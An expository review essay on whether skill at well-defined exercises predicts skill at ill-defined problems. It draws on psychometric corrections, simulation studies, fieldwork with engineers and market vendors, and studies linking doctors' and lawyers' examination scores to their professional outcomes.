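Schraw, Dunkle and Bendixen (1995), in *Cognitive processes in well-defined and ill-defined problem solving*, made the boldest case that the two kinds of problem require separate abilities. They used Karen Kitchener's three-level model of thinking, in which the lowest level covers basic tasks such as reading and calculating, the next covers monitoring one's own progress, and the highest covers judgments about what anyone can know and how certainly. On this model, ill-defined problems, which have several possible solutions and no guaranteed one, make demands on the highest level that well-defined problems, which have one guaranteed solution, do not. They therefore predicted that performance on the two kinds would be independent, and that people's self-reported beliefs about knowledge would be related only to their performance on ill-defined problems. Both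 predictions held, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds require separate cognitive processes.

The independence is the weaker half of this evidence because it rests on a missing correlation, which many faults in a test can produce. The link with beliefs is a positive finding, but it may reflect a habit more than an ability. Someone who thinks every question has one certain answer may write a one-sided essay and lose marks, even though a hint to consider the other side would have fixed the essay.

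Shin, Jonassen and McGee (2003), in *Predictors of well‐structured and ill‐structured problem solving in an astronomy simulation*, found more overlap between the two kinds of problem. Their students answered a set of well-structured questions and a set of ill-structured ones in a multimedia astronomy environment. Both sets called for open-ended answers, which the researchers graded against lists of criteria. They then used regression to estimate how much each measured trait added to a prediction of the scores once the others were taken into account. Knowledge of astronomy and skill at justifying an answer predicted scores on both sets. Attitudes to science and "regulation of cognition", meaning how well students plan and check their own thinking, predicted only the ill-structured scores.

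Giving both sets the same format was sensible, because comparing multiple-choice questions with essays would partly have measured writing skill. But a trait that is a significant predictor in one regression and not in the other may have almost the same effect in both. With 100 students, a correlation of 0.21 is statistically significant by the usual test, but one of 0.18 is not. To show that attitudes matter more for ill-structured problems, a researcher has to test the difference between the two effects.

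Hong's (1998) dissertation, *The Relationship Between Well-Structured And Ill-Structured Problem Solving In Multimedia Simulation*, set out to test whether the skills used on well-structured problems are necessary but not sufficient for ill-structured ones. If they are, failing an examination made up of well-structured problems would show that a candidate can't solve ill-structured ones, but passing would be only weak evidence that they can. Hong found that knowledge and justification skills predicted performance on both kinds of problem, and that attitudes, motivation and students' control of their own thinking also predicted performance on the ill-structured kind. These results are consistent with the idea but don't establish it. If the skills are necessary, hardly any students should do badly on the well-structured problems and well on the ill-structured ones, and a list of predictors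 doesn't show whether such students exist.

Bahar and Maker (2015), in *Cognitive Backgrounds of Problem Solving*, studied 67 third-graders at four schools in the Diné (Navajo) Nation. They compared closed mathematics problems, such as finding the price of two pencils at $2 each, with open-ended ones, such as writing as many problems as possible with the answer 9. Eight measures of ability and knowledge together explained 48.2% of the variation in scores on the closed problems and 32.3% on the open-ended ones. Only mathematical knowledge and general intelligence contributed significantly to the closed scores, while only creativity and verbal ability did so for the open-ended scores.

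With eight predictors and so few children, random numbers would explain about 12% of the variation. The standard adjustment for this lowers the two figures to about 41% and 23%. The open-ended task is also better defined than it looks, because a simple program could check every answer, whether a child writes 1 + 8, 2 + 7 or 10 − 1. Bahar and Maker varied the number of correct answers but kept a clear test of correctness, so their results provide little evidence about problems whose goal is unclear.

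### Why a low correlation can mislead

Every test score includes some luck. A student may have slept badly, revised the right chapter by chance or had a generous marker. A test's *reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people, so at a reliability of 0.5, half of the variation is luck. Researchers often estimate reliability by correlating people's scores on two equivalent versions of the test.

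Luck on one test has nothing to do with luck on another. It spreads out the scores on each test without making them rise and fall together, and so it shrinks the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

Suppose a set of exercises has a reliability of 0.7, a set of open problems has a reliability of 0.5, and the scores correlate at 0.25. The estimated correlation between the underlying abilities is then 0.25/√(0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.42. If both tests measured the same ability, the expected correlation between the scores would be only √(0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.59.

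Scores on ill-defined tasks are especially prone to measurement error. A student can finish dozens of short exercises in the time one open problem takes, so luck is less likely to average out on open problems, and markers also disagree more about the answers. With 50 participants, an observed correlation of 0.25 between scores on well-defined and ill-defined problems isn't statistically significant, and a researcher might report that the two abilities are unrelated. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.49, and correcting both ends for unreliability widens it to between −0.05 and 0.83, so the data are compatible with anything from no relation to a very strong one.

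The correction works only if the reliability figure accounts for the relevant kind of chance variation in scores. Two markers may agree closely on an essay about nuclear waste, but their agreement doesn't show whether the same student would do as well on an essay about traffic. If a researcher puts the markers' agreement into the formula, the correction will usually be too small. The correction also doesn't improve predictions, so an employer who has only the actual scores has to work with the uncorrected figure of 0.25.

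Testing people with similar abilities lowers the correlation further. Suppose scores on exercises and open problems correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, and a university admits students whose exercise scores vary only half as much as the population's. If the relation between the scores is otherwise the same, the correlation among those students is about 0.28. An ability can matter a great deal and still barely distinguish the members of a selected group. Height similarly predicts little about success among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall.

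How researchers score the open task can also make a correlation disappear. *Problem Space Matters*, a paper on a German programme for gifted children, describes earlier work with two tasks that both used geometric patterns in a small grid. In one, children completed a pattern that had a single correct answer; in the other, they invented their own. When researchers scored the invented patterns by how often the children used each kind of relation, scores on the two tasks did not correlate, which looked like evidence of two separate abilities. The researchers later added a score for the complexity of the relations and for whether a child had carried them through every row and column. Among children in grades 1 to 4, that score correlated with the closed test, while a separate score for varied ideas correlated with a test of creative drawing.

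### Running a simulated factory

Research on "complex problem solving" went through the same reversal on a larger scale. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dietrich Dörner and other psychologists began asking people to run computer simulations of a small town or a business. They wanted problems with many connected variables, hidden information, conflicting goals, and conditions that changed even when the player did nothing. Early studies found almost no correlation between success in these simulations and intelligence test scores, and some researchers inferred that there was a separate ability, which they called "operative intelligence". *The Impact of Symmetry*, a later paper on reasoning and working memory, attributes the low correlations to the early simulations' design flaws and poor reliability.

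Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015), in *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between the two. Süß and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, break this down into 0.34 for simulations modelled on real life and 0.58 for "minimally complex systems", which are artificial simulations with few variables. They explain the gap partly by the greater reliability of the small systems. They also point out that real-world knowledge is useless in an invented system, so performance there depends more on reasoning.

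They tested the realistic kind on 137 students from 13 Berlin high schools, using a simulated shirt factory called Tailorshop. It has 27 variables, of which the player sets 10. Raising wages, for example, affects the workers' motivation, which in turn affects how many shirts they make. Each student ran the factory twice for 12 simulated months, with different starting conditions, and was scored by the rank of their total assets at the end. The two runs correlated at 0.67, so a single run would have been a rather noisy measure.

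General intelligence correlated with success at only 0.22, and reasoning, one of its components, at 0.34. Numerical reasoning had the highest correlation, at 0.36, or 0.43 after correction for unreliability. A broad intelligence score also includes quickness and memory, which mattered little in the factory, so a researcher using only that score would have underestimated the overlap.

Knowledge predicted success better than any of these measures. Before the scored runs, the students took a test on how the factory worked and what actions would help, and their results correlated with success at 0.51. Once Süß and Kretzschmar allowed for knowledge, reasoning had no significant direct effect. They suggest that good reasoners had learned more economics beforehand, or were better at working out from general knowledge how an unfamiliar factory might behave. In a second study, 152 university students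 managed a simulated forestry company, and reasoning was again the only kind of intelligence that mattered. They concluded from the two studies that there is too little evidence to treat complex problem solving as a separate ability. They note, however, that in earlier research, adding scores from the forestry simulation to general intelligence had improved predictions of success in education and work.

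These studies make a good case for a shared ability, but it covers only some ill-defined problems. Even if players can see little of how a simulated factory works, scoring it by total assets gives them a definite test of success. *Investigating Planning and Non-Targeted Exploration in PIAAC 2012* treats whether a problem has hidden, changing workings as separate from how well structured it is. It describes the problem-solving tasks in two large international surveys, PISA 2012 and PIAAC 2012, as fairly well structured, with best solutions fixed in advance. The simulations therefore show that reasoning helps when facts are missing, but they provide much less evidence about what helps when the goal is missing, as it was for the client who wanted to know whether to buy three payments.

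Researchers can't easily close this gap by making the goals vaguer. Süß and Kretzschmar acknowledge that people seldom face a single well-defined goal in life, but they note that without one, a standard score may penalise a player for pursuing a different aim. Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, complain that the concern with reliable measurement has pushed the content of complex problems into the background. *When Less Is Less* raises a related objection to a study that compared one run of Tailorshop with 28 small artificial tasks. It argues that the small tasks had a built-in advantage in reliability because there were more of them, and that solving many simple problems is not the same as solving a complex one.

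Even a perfect correlation would only show that people rank in the same order on both kinds of problem. If every student scored 60 points lower on open problems than on exercises, the correlation would still be 1. An examiner could then use the exercises alone to identify the strongest students, but couldn't conclude that any of them was good enough to advise a client.

### Designers and puzzle solvers thinking aloud

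Vinod Goel and Peter Pirolli studied how people work rather than how they rank. They recorded professional designers talking through a task and compared the transcripts with published transcripts of people solving puzzles. *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces* (Goel, 1992) covers three designers and two undergraduates. An architect designed an automated post office for the Berkeley campus, a mechanical engineer designed a postal machine to go in it, and an instructional designer planned a course on a piece of software. Each designer had a one-page brief and two to three hours, and could question the experimenter, who played the client.

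The undergraduates had to replace each letter in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT with a digit so that the sum works, given that D is 5. Much of this is deduction. The last column is 5 + 5, so T must be 0, with 1 to carry. The next column to the left is L + L + 1, so R must be odd. In the first column, 5 + G makes R, so R must be more than 5, which leaves 7 and 9.

Goel and Pirolli divided the designers' transcripts into single thoughts averaging eight seconds, and coded the puzzle transcripts with a modified version of the same scheme. Explicit deduction produced 41% of the puzzle solvers' statements and 1.3% of the designers'. The architect divided the post office into 34 parts, such as the roof and the flow of traffic, and made 7.4% of the 1,122 possible links between them. One puzzle solver worked with six columns and made 20% of the 30 possible links. The solver has to attend to the next column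 when a digit is carried, while an architect can choose which connections to pursue.

The designers also tried to change the problem, sometimes pressing the client to alter the brief to suit a solution they already knew. In a puzzle, this would count as not attempting the problem. The designers set unfinished parts aside and returned to them later, and they improved early ideas instead of discarding them. Puzzle solvers who followed a wrong path usually had to start again, having gained little from the attempt.

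It isn't clear how much of this contrast comes from how well defined the tasks were. The designers were professionals working in their own fields, the puzzle solvers were students, and design problems are much larger than letter puzzles. No participant did both tasks, so the study can't show whether good puzzle solvers make good designers. Goel also concedes that the two activities are hard to tell apart in their single steps, and that the differences appear only in a more abstract description.

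That concession means Simon's view could still be right. In *Knowledge and Processes in Design*, Pirolli (1992) reports on a computer simulation he built to produce the same written output as one instructional designer, in the same order. The simulation used about 300 rules within Soar, a general problem-solving program descended from Newell and Simon's work, and finished the task in 1,050 decision cycles. A conventional problem solver can therefore reproduce one designer's work, at least when a researcher who has studied the transcript supplies the rules. This doesn't show that it could design a course for a new client.

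Another group of studies compares experts with novices on the same open problem. In 1983 James Voss and colleagues asked people to imagine running the Soviet agriculture ministry after several years of poor harvests, and to explain how they would raise production. Specialists on the Soviet Union spent much of their effort working out why the harvests were poor. They traced the history, grouped separate causes under a more general one, and argued at length for a solution. Undergraduates tended to list causes and attach a remedy to each. Chemists, who had long scientific training but no special knowledge of the Soviet Union, answered much as the undergraduates did.

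The chemists' answers are evidence against a general skill at ill-defined problems that experts can use in any field, though the chemists may have known too little about the topic to apply such a skill. Schraagen, in *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*, separated these two possibilities somewhat better by asking people with different amounts of expertise to design an experiment in an area new to them. The experts divided up the problem systematically even though they didn't know the topic. Some of what they had learned was evidently more general than facts about a topic, although the task was still in their own field.

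A more orderly approach doesn't guarantee a better answer. Spence and Brucks (1997), in *The Moderating Effects of Problem Characteristics*, started from research in which experts' decisions were hardly better than novices'. They proposed that expertise helps most when a problem is moderately structured and least when it is highly structured or highly unstructured. In their experiment, which used a moderately ill-structured problem, experts chose fewer but more telling pieces of information than novices.

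## Observation of people at work

In a laboratory, the researcher chooses the problem and decides what to tell the solver. Even the architect who designed a post office for Goel and Pirolli worked from a one-page brief. Other researchers have gone to engineers, shoppers and street vendors to see what problems they face when no experimenter sets the task, and how well they cope.

### Engineers' accounts of their problems

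In 2000, Jonassen sorted problems into eleven types, ordered roughly from well structured to ill structured: logical problems, algorithms, story problems, rule-using problems, decisions, troubleshooting, diagnosis-solution, strategic performance (such as flying an aircraft in combat), case analysis, design and dilemmas. Engineering students mostly practise story problems, in which they turn a description into equations, solve for the unknowns and check the values against the description. Jonassen argued that different types require different mental processes, so years of story problems might do little to improve a graduate's skill at design or troubleshooting.

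For *Everyday Problem Solving in Engineering* (2005), Jonassen, Strobel and Lee interviewed more than 100 working engineers and asked each to describe a problem from their career. They indexed these stories to build a library of realistic cases for engineering courses. According to Jonassen and Strobel's 2006 summary of the project, the index proved too insensitive, so they went back to the interviews, coded them for recurring features and merged overlapping categories.

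Goals were uncertain and often conflicted. An engineer who finds that a beam is too weak can specify a larger one, but it will weigh and cost more. Nickel, Hurst and Duimering (2024), in *Contextual influences on trade-offs in engineering design*, also used interviews to study such conflicts, and traced them partly to the designers' work setting. Budgets and deadlines constrained the engineers in Jonassen's study more than technical standards did, and the criteria for success were usually not engineering ones either. A structural engineer may reject a demonstrably safe design because the builder lacks the money, materials or labour for it.

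The knowledge needed for a job was nearly always spread across a team. At one firm in *The mathematical components of engineering expertise*, a few per cent of the engineers were specialists who acted as consultants on mathematical problems that the general designers couldn't readily solve. Unexpected trouble complicated nearly every job described in the interviews. Most jobs could also be done in several ways, and the engineers chose among them more by experience than by any engineering standard.

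These interviews are better evidence that such features occur than that they dominate an ordinary working week. Jonassen and Strobel assumed from the start that most engineering problems were ill structured, and wanted to learn what made them so. An engineer who has to pick one problem from a whole career will also tend to pick a memorable one that ended well rather than a routine calculation.

For *Compound Problem Solving* (2007), Strobel followed one engineer more closely for a year, through ten long interviews and about five hours of observation. He was a 65-year-old contractor who designed and repaired steel mills. One mill had developed a five-second delay between production cycles, which at 10,000 cycles a year would add up to almost 14 hours of lost production. The goal was exact, and anyone with a stopwatch could test a repair, but nobody knew the cause. The contractor had standard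 procedures for taking measurements and replacing parts. The difficult work was interpreting the measurements and deciding where to look next.

In another job, he installed a line that had to produce 200 tubes in 20 cycles of ten minutes each. The existing capacity and the target were fully specified, but he could reach the target in many ways, and to choose among them he had to forecast what each would cost and what else it would affect. McCarthy would have counted both jobs as well defined, at least for the delay and the production rate, because each has a definite test of success. The starting state was unknown in the first job, and the choice of steps was left open in the second. An examiner could therefore build a test from work like this, keep an answer key, and still leave candidates to find out what was wrong.

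Strobel then looked for the same mixture in 90 of the engineers' stories. Most contained at least one smaller problem inside the main one, usually of a different type, such as a textbook calculation during troubleshooting or a decision during a design. In some stories, the crucial difficulty was moving from one part to the next. He tried to classify the mixtures more finely, but this would have produced about eighty combinations. That may be because engineering is so varied, or only because the scheme had too many categories.

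### Choosing a model before calculating

Julie Gainsburg, who studies mathematics education, observed and interviewed structural engineers at two firms for *The Mathematical Disposition of Structural Engineers* (Gainsburg, 2007). Because she watched them work, her evidence depends less on what they remembered. Three of the four tasks she observed concerned buildings that did not yet exist. The fourth concerned an existing building, but the engineers knew it almost entirely from 50-year-old drawings. In every case they had to work on a model, a simplified description of the structure to which they could apply mathematics.

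*Learning to Model in Engineering* (Gainsburg, 2013) describes modelling as a cycle of six steps. The engineer identifies something in the world, simplifies it, expresses the simplified version mathematically, does the mathematics, interprets the result and tests it against reality. In a story problem, the first two steps have usually been done already. Structural engineers had the most difficulty with simplifying, because they had to understand how a structure would behave before they could tell what was safe to leave out. They could rarely test their results against reality, except by waiting to see whether the finished building stood up.

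A beam shows how much the second step can matter. Suppose it spans 8 metres and carries 10 kilonewtons on each metre, roughly the weight of a tonne. The engineer has to decide how to represent the joints at its ends. If they let the beam turn freely, the largest bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam, is

10 × 8²/8 = 80 kilonewton-metres.

If the joints hold the ends rigid, the divisor is 12 and the largest moment is 53.3. Real joints fall somewhere between these two assumptions. A beam that can withstand a moment of 70 fails under the first assumption and passes under the second, although the arithmetic is correct both times.

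Gainsburg found that the engineers' main challenge was typically to identify suitable assumptions and justify them. Once they had done so, they could usually show that the design was sound by following steps from a codebook or pressing "solve" in a computer program. If the result was unacceptable, they had to decide whether to change the design or the assumptions. A thicker beam costs money. Treating the joints as rigid avoids that expense, but if the real joints turn, the structure could fail in a way the model doesn't show.

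The engineers called the ability to make such choices "engineering judgment", and they valued it more than skill at mathematics. They drew on theory, physical intuition, experience and one another's opinions, and checked calculated results against what they expected. An engineer whom Gainsburg calls Kevin first worked out the answer by approximate hand methods. Building departments and reviewers expected a computer analysis, so he then arranged his model to agree with that answer. He said the challenge was to "make the computer come up with the right answer". This may well be expertise, but it means that the computer analysis is not an independent check on his first estimate. A building that stands for decades doesn't show that the model was good either, since a generous safety margin can make up for a poor one.

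Schön called this kind of work "problem setting". Putting more advanced mathematics in a test would not be enough to assess it. Gainsburg (2012), in *Developing Skeptical Reverence for Mathematics*, reports that the mathematics in the engineers' daily work was mostly what American schools teach by ninth grade (about age 15), though the engineers applied it with impressive fluency. She also interviewed ten civil engineering students and two recent graduates. Students with no work experience were more likely to believe that their class exercises matched real jobs. Many judged whether an answer was realistic by comparing it with worked examples from the same class.

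### Arithmetic in the market and on paper

Unlike the studies of engineers, research on everyday arithmetic compares people's test scores with their work, often using the same people and closely matched sums. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann bought fruit and vegetables from child vendors at open-air markets in Brazil. They asked for unusual quantities so that the children had to calculate the prices rather than remember them, and later gave the children the same sums as a school test.

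The anthropologist Jean Lave compared their results with those of two American studies. In one, Michael Murtaugh accompanied grocery shoppers in California and recorded how they worked out which of two products was the better buy. In the other, Sylvia Scribner and colleagues observed workers who assembled orders in the refrigerated warehouse of a Baltimore dairy. The researchers designed the tests to be comparable to the sums they had seen people do. Lave (1985), in *Introduction: Situationally Specific Practice*, gives these averages:

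| People | Correct in the everyday setting | Correct on a school-type test |
|---|---|---|
| Child market vendors, Brazil | 99% | 74% |
| Grocery shoppers, California | 98% | 59% |
| Dairy warehouse workers, Baltimore | No errors seen | 64% |

On the tests, people tended to use the written procedures they had learned at school, even when they no longer remembered them well enough to get the answer. At work they instead invented convenient units. The dairy workers calculated with the price of a whole case, and Liberian tailors measured cloth in "trousers' worth", a unit of one and a quarter yards. Lave also mentions an American schoolteacher, James Herndon, who found that one of his pupils was paid to keep score for a bowling team of eight. When Herndon set bowling-score problems in class, the pupil couldn't solve them.

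Some of the gap probably comes from how the researchers counted. Lave notes that people in everyday settings often made mistakes at first and corrected them before reaching a decision, so the high figures describe final answers. The shoppers also had some choice about which sums to attempt, and used arithmetic only after narrowing the options to two on other grounds, whereas people taking a test have to attempt every question. The samples were also small. The best-known version of the Brazilian study covered five children in Recife, and the supermarket figure comes from purchases of 65 items.

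A much larger study in India also tests the reverse case. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues sent researchers to buy vegetables from children working in markets (MIT News, *Study in India shows kids use different math skills at work*, 2025). A typical purchase was 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram. The child had to add 16 and 21 to get 37, then give 163 rupees in change from a 200-rupee note. Among 201 working children in Kolkata, between 95% and 98% solved such problems by the second try, but only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number on a national school test.

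The researchers then turned to 200 pupils from 17 Delhi schools who did not work in markets. With pencil, paper and unlimited time, 96% could solve typical problems. In a pretend market, with the same aids and no time limit, the figure fell to 60%. A further experiment with more than 200 children compared the two groups directly:

| Task | Working children | Schoolchildren without jobs |
|---|---|---|
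| Market transaction, limited time, no pencil or paper | 85% | 10% |
| Division and subtraction with pencil and paper | 45% | 59% |
| Word problem about buying two vegetables, no aids | About a third | Under 1% |

Someone can therefore fail the exercise but do the work, or pass it and fail at the work. In the first two rows, the sums and the aids differ as well as the setting, so these rows don't isolate the effect of the setting. The pupils' fall from 96% to 60% is clearer evidence, because they still had the paper and the time.

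Yet all of these problems are well defined. The potatoes and onions cost 37 rupees in both the market and the classroom, and a customer or a teacher can check the answer. The gap shows that a change of setting can hurt performance even when the goal, the facts and the test of success are all clear.

The evidence also doesn't justify concluding that school and the market involve separate kinds of arithmetic. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock (2008), in *School mathematics and its everyday other?*, re-examined four cases from Lave's 1988 book *Cognition in Practice* and questioned whether they demonstrate two kinds. In *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, Geoffrey Saxe found that candy sellers who had been to school used limited parts of what they had learned there. Many of the working children in *The Untapped Math Skills of Working Children in India* could price hypothetical sales of goods they didn't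 sell, so their skill extended beyond their own stalls.

### Whether exercises are a foundation

Despite the Indian results, Duflo told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that switching entirely to concrete problems would be a mistake, because children who are extremely good at those can't solve abstract ones. Her point is about schooling, but a similar objection applies to the professions, where skill at exercises may be necessary but not sufficient for open-ended work. Hong set out to test this possibility.

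The engineers' work gives this objection some support. The steel contractor had to take accurate measurements before he could interpret them, and the structural engineers couldn't imagine doing their jobs without mathematics. According to Gainsburg, new engineers start with small, standard parts of projects and take on larger and less typical parts over several years. The market children are a counterexample only for a narrow kind of work. They could practise similar sales every day, and a customer who paid too much might complain at once, whereas engineers can't wait for a beam to fall to find out that they designed it badly.

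But this doesn't establish that engineers need the particular exercises they do at university, because neither Jonassen's interviews nor Gainsburg's fieldwork compared engineers who had practised such exercises with similar people who had not. The lack of such a comparison also weakens Jonassen's opposite conclusion, in *Engineers as Problem Solvers* (2015), that learning to solve classroom problems does not effectively prepare graduates for workplace ones. He cites the interviews for how the two kinds of problem differ. That difference makes poor preparation plausible, but to measure how well the exercises prepare graduates, researchers would have to follow graduates with different training into their jobs. When Gainsburg reviewed courses that have engineering students build and revise their own models, no study had yet evaluated whether the courses improved graduates' performance at work.

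## Whether examinations predict professional performance in people

Doctors and lawyers sit standard examinations before they practise alone, and hospital records, supervisors' ratings and disciplinary registers contain information about their later work. Researchers can compare examination scores with this information to find out whether people with higher scores go on to do better work. They can't tell from the comparison whether preparing for the examination made anyone better at the work, which was the open question about engineers' exercises.

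### From a score to a claim about competence

The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats the use of a test score as an argument in which each step needs its own evidence. Suppose a trainee adviser answers 14 of 20 present-value exercises correctly. *Scoring* is the step from what she wrote to a score of 70%, and it fails if the answer key is wrong. *Generalisation* is the step from 70% on these exercises to roughly 70% on others like them. *Extrapolation* is the step from her performance on such exercises to her performance in advising clients. A licensing body then adds a decision rule, such as a pass mark.

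Evidence that an examination predicts scores on other examinations (generalisation) is easy to mistake for evidence that it predicts performance at work (extrapolation). *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* reviews research on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors take in three parts. In one study of trainees in family medicine, scores on the first two parts predicted scores on a later written examination but did not correlate with the ratings that the training programmes gave. In a study of trainees in blood diseases and cancer, the scores again predicted a later examination, but not how many awards or publications the trainees earned.

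The trainee's 20 exercises all state the interest rate, so they can't show whether she would notice a missing one. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), calls this fault "construct underrepresentation", meaning that the test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. Scores can also depend on things the test isn't meant to measure. Difficult wording lowers the scores of poor readers on a test of subject knowledge, and a musician who already knows the piece gets too high a mark for sight-reading. Messick insists that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself. Because scores depend partly on who is answering, an interpretation that holds for one group may not hold for another.

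### Doctors' scores and their patients

The largest of these studies concerns hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating hospital inpatients. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) linked the certification scores of 6,898 newly trained American hospitalists to 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. They compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between patients.

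Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). They were also 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days. Since 3.5% of all patients died within a week, the first difference comes to about three deaths per 1,000 stays. At 30 days, patients of the top-scoring doctors were only 3.5% less likely to have died, and the gap in readmissions had disappeared.

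The supervisors' ratings from the end of training predicted none of these outcomes, even though the supervisors had watched the doctors at work. But the ratings may capture other parts of the job, such as professionalism and communication, which a knowledge examination largely leaves out. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that doctors with better ratings for these skills later got better reviews from patients in their first year of working alone.

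The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which sets the certification examination and employs Gray, announced the result in *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024). In the announcement, one of the researchers said that the examinations measure knowledge that "directly translates into improved outcomes". The study can't establish that the knowledge caused the better outcomes, because high scorers may also have trained at better hospitals, and comparing doctors who now work in the same place doesn't correct for where they trained.

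A second study by the board covered more than 4,000 practising hospitalists and 260,000 stays. Doctors in the top quarter on its continuing knowledge assessment again had 8% fewer patient deaths within seven days than those in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 per 1,000 stays according to the ACEHP Almanac. ABIM (2025) explains that the doctors had treated these patients in the two years before taking the test. The result therefore shows a correlation between knowledge and outcomes, but doesn't show that scores predict later outcomes.

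American doctors must pass the USMLE to get a licence. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) studied 150,907 patients with one of five serious conditions, such as pneumonia or heart failure, who were treated by 1,744 doctors in Pennsylvania. A score one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average score and one at the 84th percentile, went with 6% lower odds of dying in hospital (confidence interval 1% to 11%). Since 2.7% of patients died, that is about 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The difference is small for any one patient, but if the link is causal, it amounts to about 240 deaths across the whole sample.

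Patient mortality is a crude measure of a doctor's ability. Abulela and colleagues attribute about 5% of the variability in mortality to differences between doctors and 12% to differences between hospitals, so even a perfect test of doctors could explain only a little of it. The USMLE explains much less than a perfect test would. Their statistical model implies that patients of a doctor one standard deviation better than average at keeping patients alive have roughly a third lower odds of death, while an examination score one standard deviation higher is associated with only 6% lower odds. This gap is large, although some of the spread between doctors may come from unrecorded differences between their patients.

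An earlier analysis of the same Pennsylvania records had reached nearly the same figure. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), on a medical education blog, raised many objections to it. The researchers worked with the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the examination, and candidates' fees paid for the study. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because they don't have the scores. It attributed each patient's outcome to one doctor, though emergency staff, radiologists and consultants all contributed to the treatment. And because training programmes use USMLE scores to choose applicants, a slightly better score may lead to better training, which may then be what saves patients.

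Teamwork is a weaker explanation of the result than it seems. If the quality of colleagues' work is unrelated to the attending doctor's score, it mostly adds noise, which is more likely to hide a real link than to create a false one. The objection about training is harder to answer, but it matters less to a patient choosing between two doctors than to an examiner who wants to claim that the test measures clinical skill, because a score can predict performance well for reasons unrelated to the test's content.

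### Lawyers' scores and their reputations

Lawyers' results are harder to count than patients' deaths, so a research team in Nevada compared the bar examination scores of 524 recently admitted lawyers with ratings from supervisors, peers and judges who knew their work. The raters scored the lawyers from 1 to 5 on 26 skills, such as identifying the relevant facts and writing persuasively. Lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher on their first attempt at the examination received ratings about 0.1 points higher from supervisors and 0.2 points higher from judges, but no higher from peers. The researchers judged these effects too small to matter in practice.

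That verdict depends on what the effect is compared with. Nearly all the ratings fell between 3 and 5, so 0.2 points is a tenth of the range the raters used. The scores alone explained at most 12% of the variation in any group's ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, and few hiring tests do better. The sample is also weak because only 37% of the lawyers the team approached took part, and they named their own raters.

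The performance test, in which candidates carry out a practical legal task, is the most realistic part of the examination, but its scores explained at most 3% of the variation in any group's ratings. The figure was 2% for the essays on legal subjects and 10% for the multiple-choice questions. Low reliability may explain part of the gap between the performance test and the multiple-choice section, since the performance test has only one or two tasks and the multiple-choice section has 200 questions. Replacing short questions with a realistic task may therefore make a test a worse predictor, even if it improves the content.

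Other researchers have used disciplinary records. Some have projected that a lower pass mark in California would admit more lawyers who later face discipline, though their data were imperfect and they did not claim that low scores cause misconduct. In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* reports that doctors who did worse in postgraduate examinations were more likely to be sanctioned later. However, discipline is a poor measure of skill, because it is rare (about one American lawyer in 400 was disciplined in 2019) and because a lawyer can lose a client's case through ignorance without breaking any rule.

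### The people who never start work

All these studies leave out people who never got a licence. The doctors in Pennsylvania had passed every part of the USMLE, and the lawyers in Nevada had all eventually passed the bar examination. Abulela and colleagues argue that this probably makes the link look weaker than it is, for the same reason that selecting students by their exercise scores lowers the correlation between exercises and open problems.

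Studies can observe only the people who pass, which weakens the measured correlation between examination scores and performance. The size of this effect depends on how many people fail. If the correlation would be 0.30 with everyone allowed to practise, and the relation is a straight line, excluding the lowest tenth of candidates lowers it only to about 0.26, and excluding the lower half lowers it to 0.19. A modest failure rate therefore can't make a strong predictor look weak, as long as the relation is a straight line. But a doctor may be dangerous below some level of knowledge, while further knowledge above that level may add little. Most of the examination's benefit would then come from keeping out people whose performance is never studied.

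In the Nevada sample, 84 lawyers had failed the bar exam at their first attempt, and about half of them later received average or better ratings. This is only partial evidence about people who score below the pass mark, because these lawyers had studied again and passed, and their ratings don't show how people who never passed would have performed.

The better evidence comes from four American states that used to license graduates of local law schools without a bar examination and ended this "diploma privilege" in the 1980s. *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (2021) compares the lawyers licensed before and after the change, and finds similar rates of public sanctions over the first decade of their careers. The earlier group must have included people who would have failed the examination, so the finding suggests that the examination did not keep out many lawyers who would soon have faced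 sanctions. It can't show whether the two groups gave equally good advice.

### What hiring tests predict

Employers have tested applicants for many occupations besides medicine and law. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published an influential summary of how well various tests predict job performance. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain why their 2022 review of the existing meta-analyses lowered many of the estimates. The figures below are correlations with overall job performance, corrected for unreliable measures of performance and, where the data justified it, for the narrow range of people hired.

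| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview, with prepared questions | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample, in which the applicant does part of the job | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

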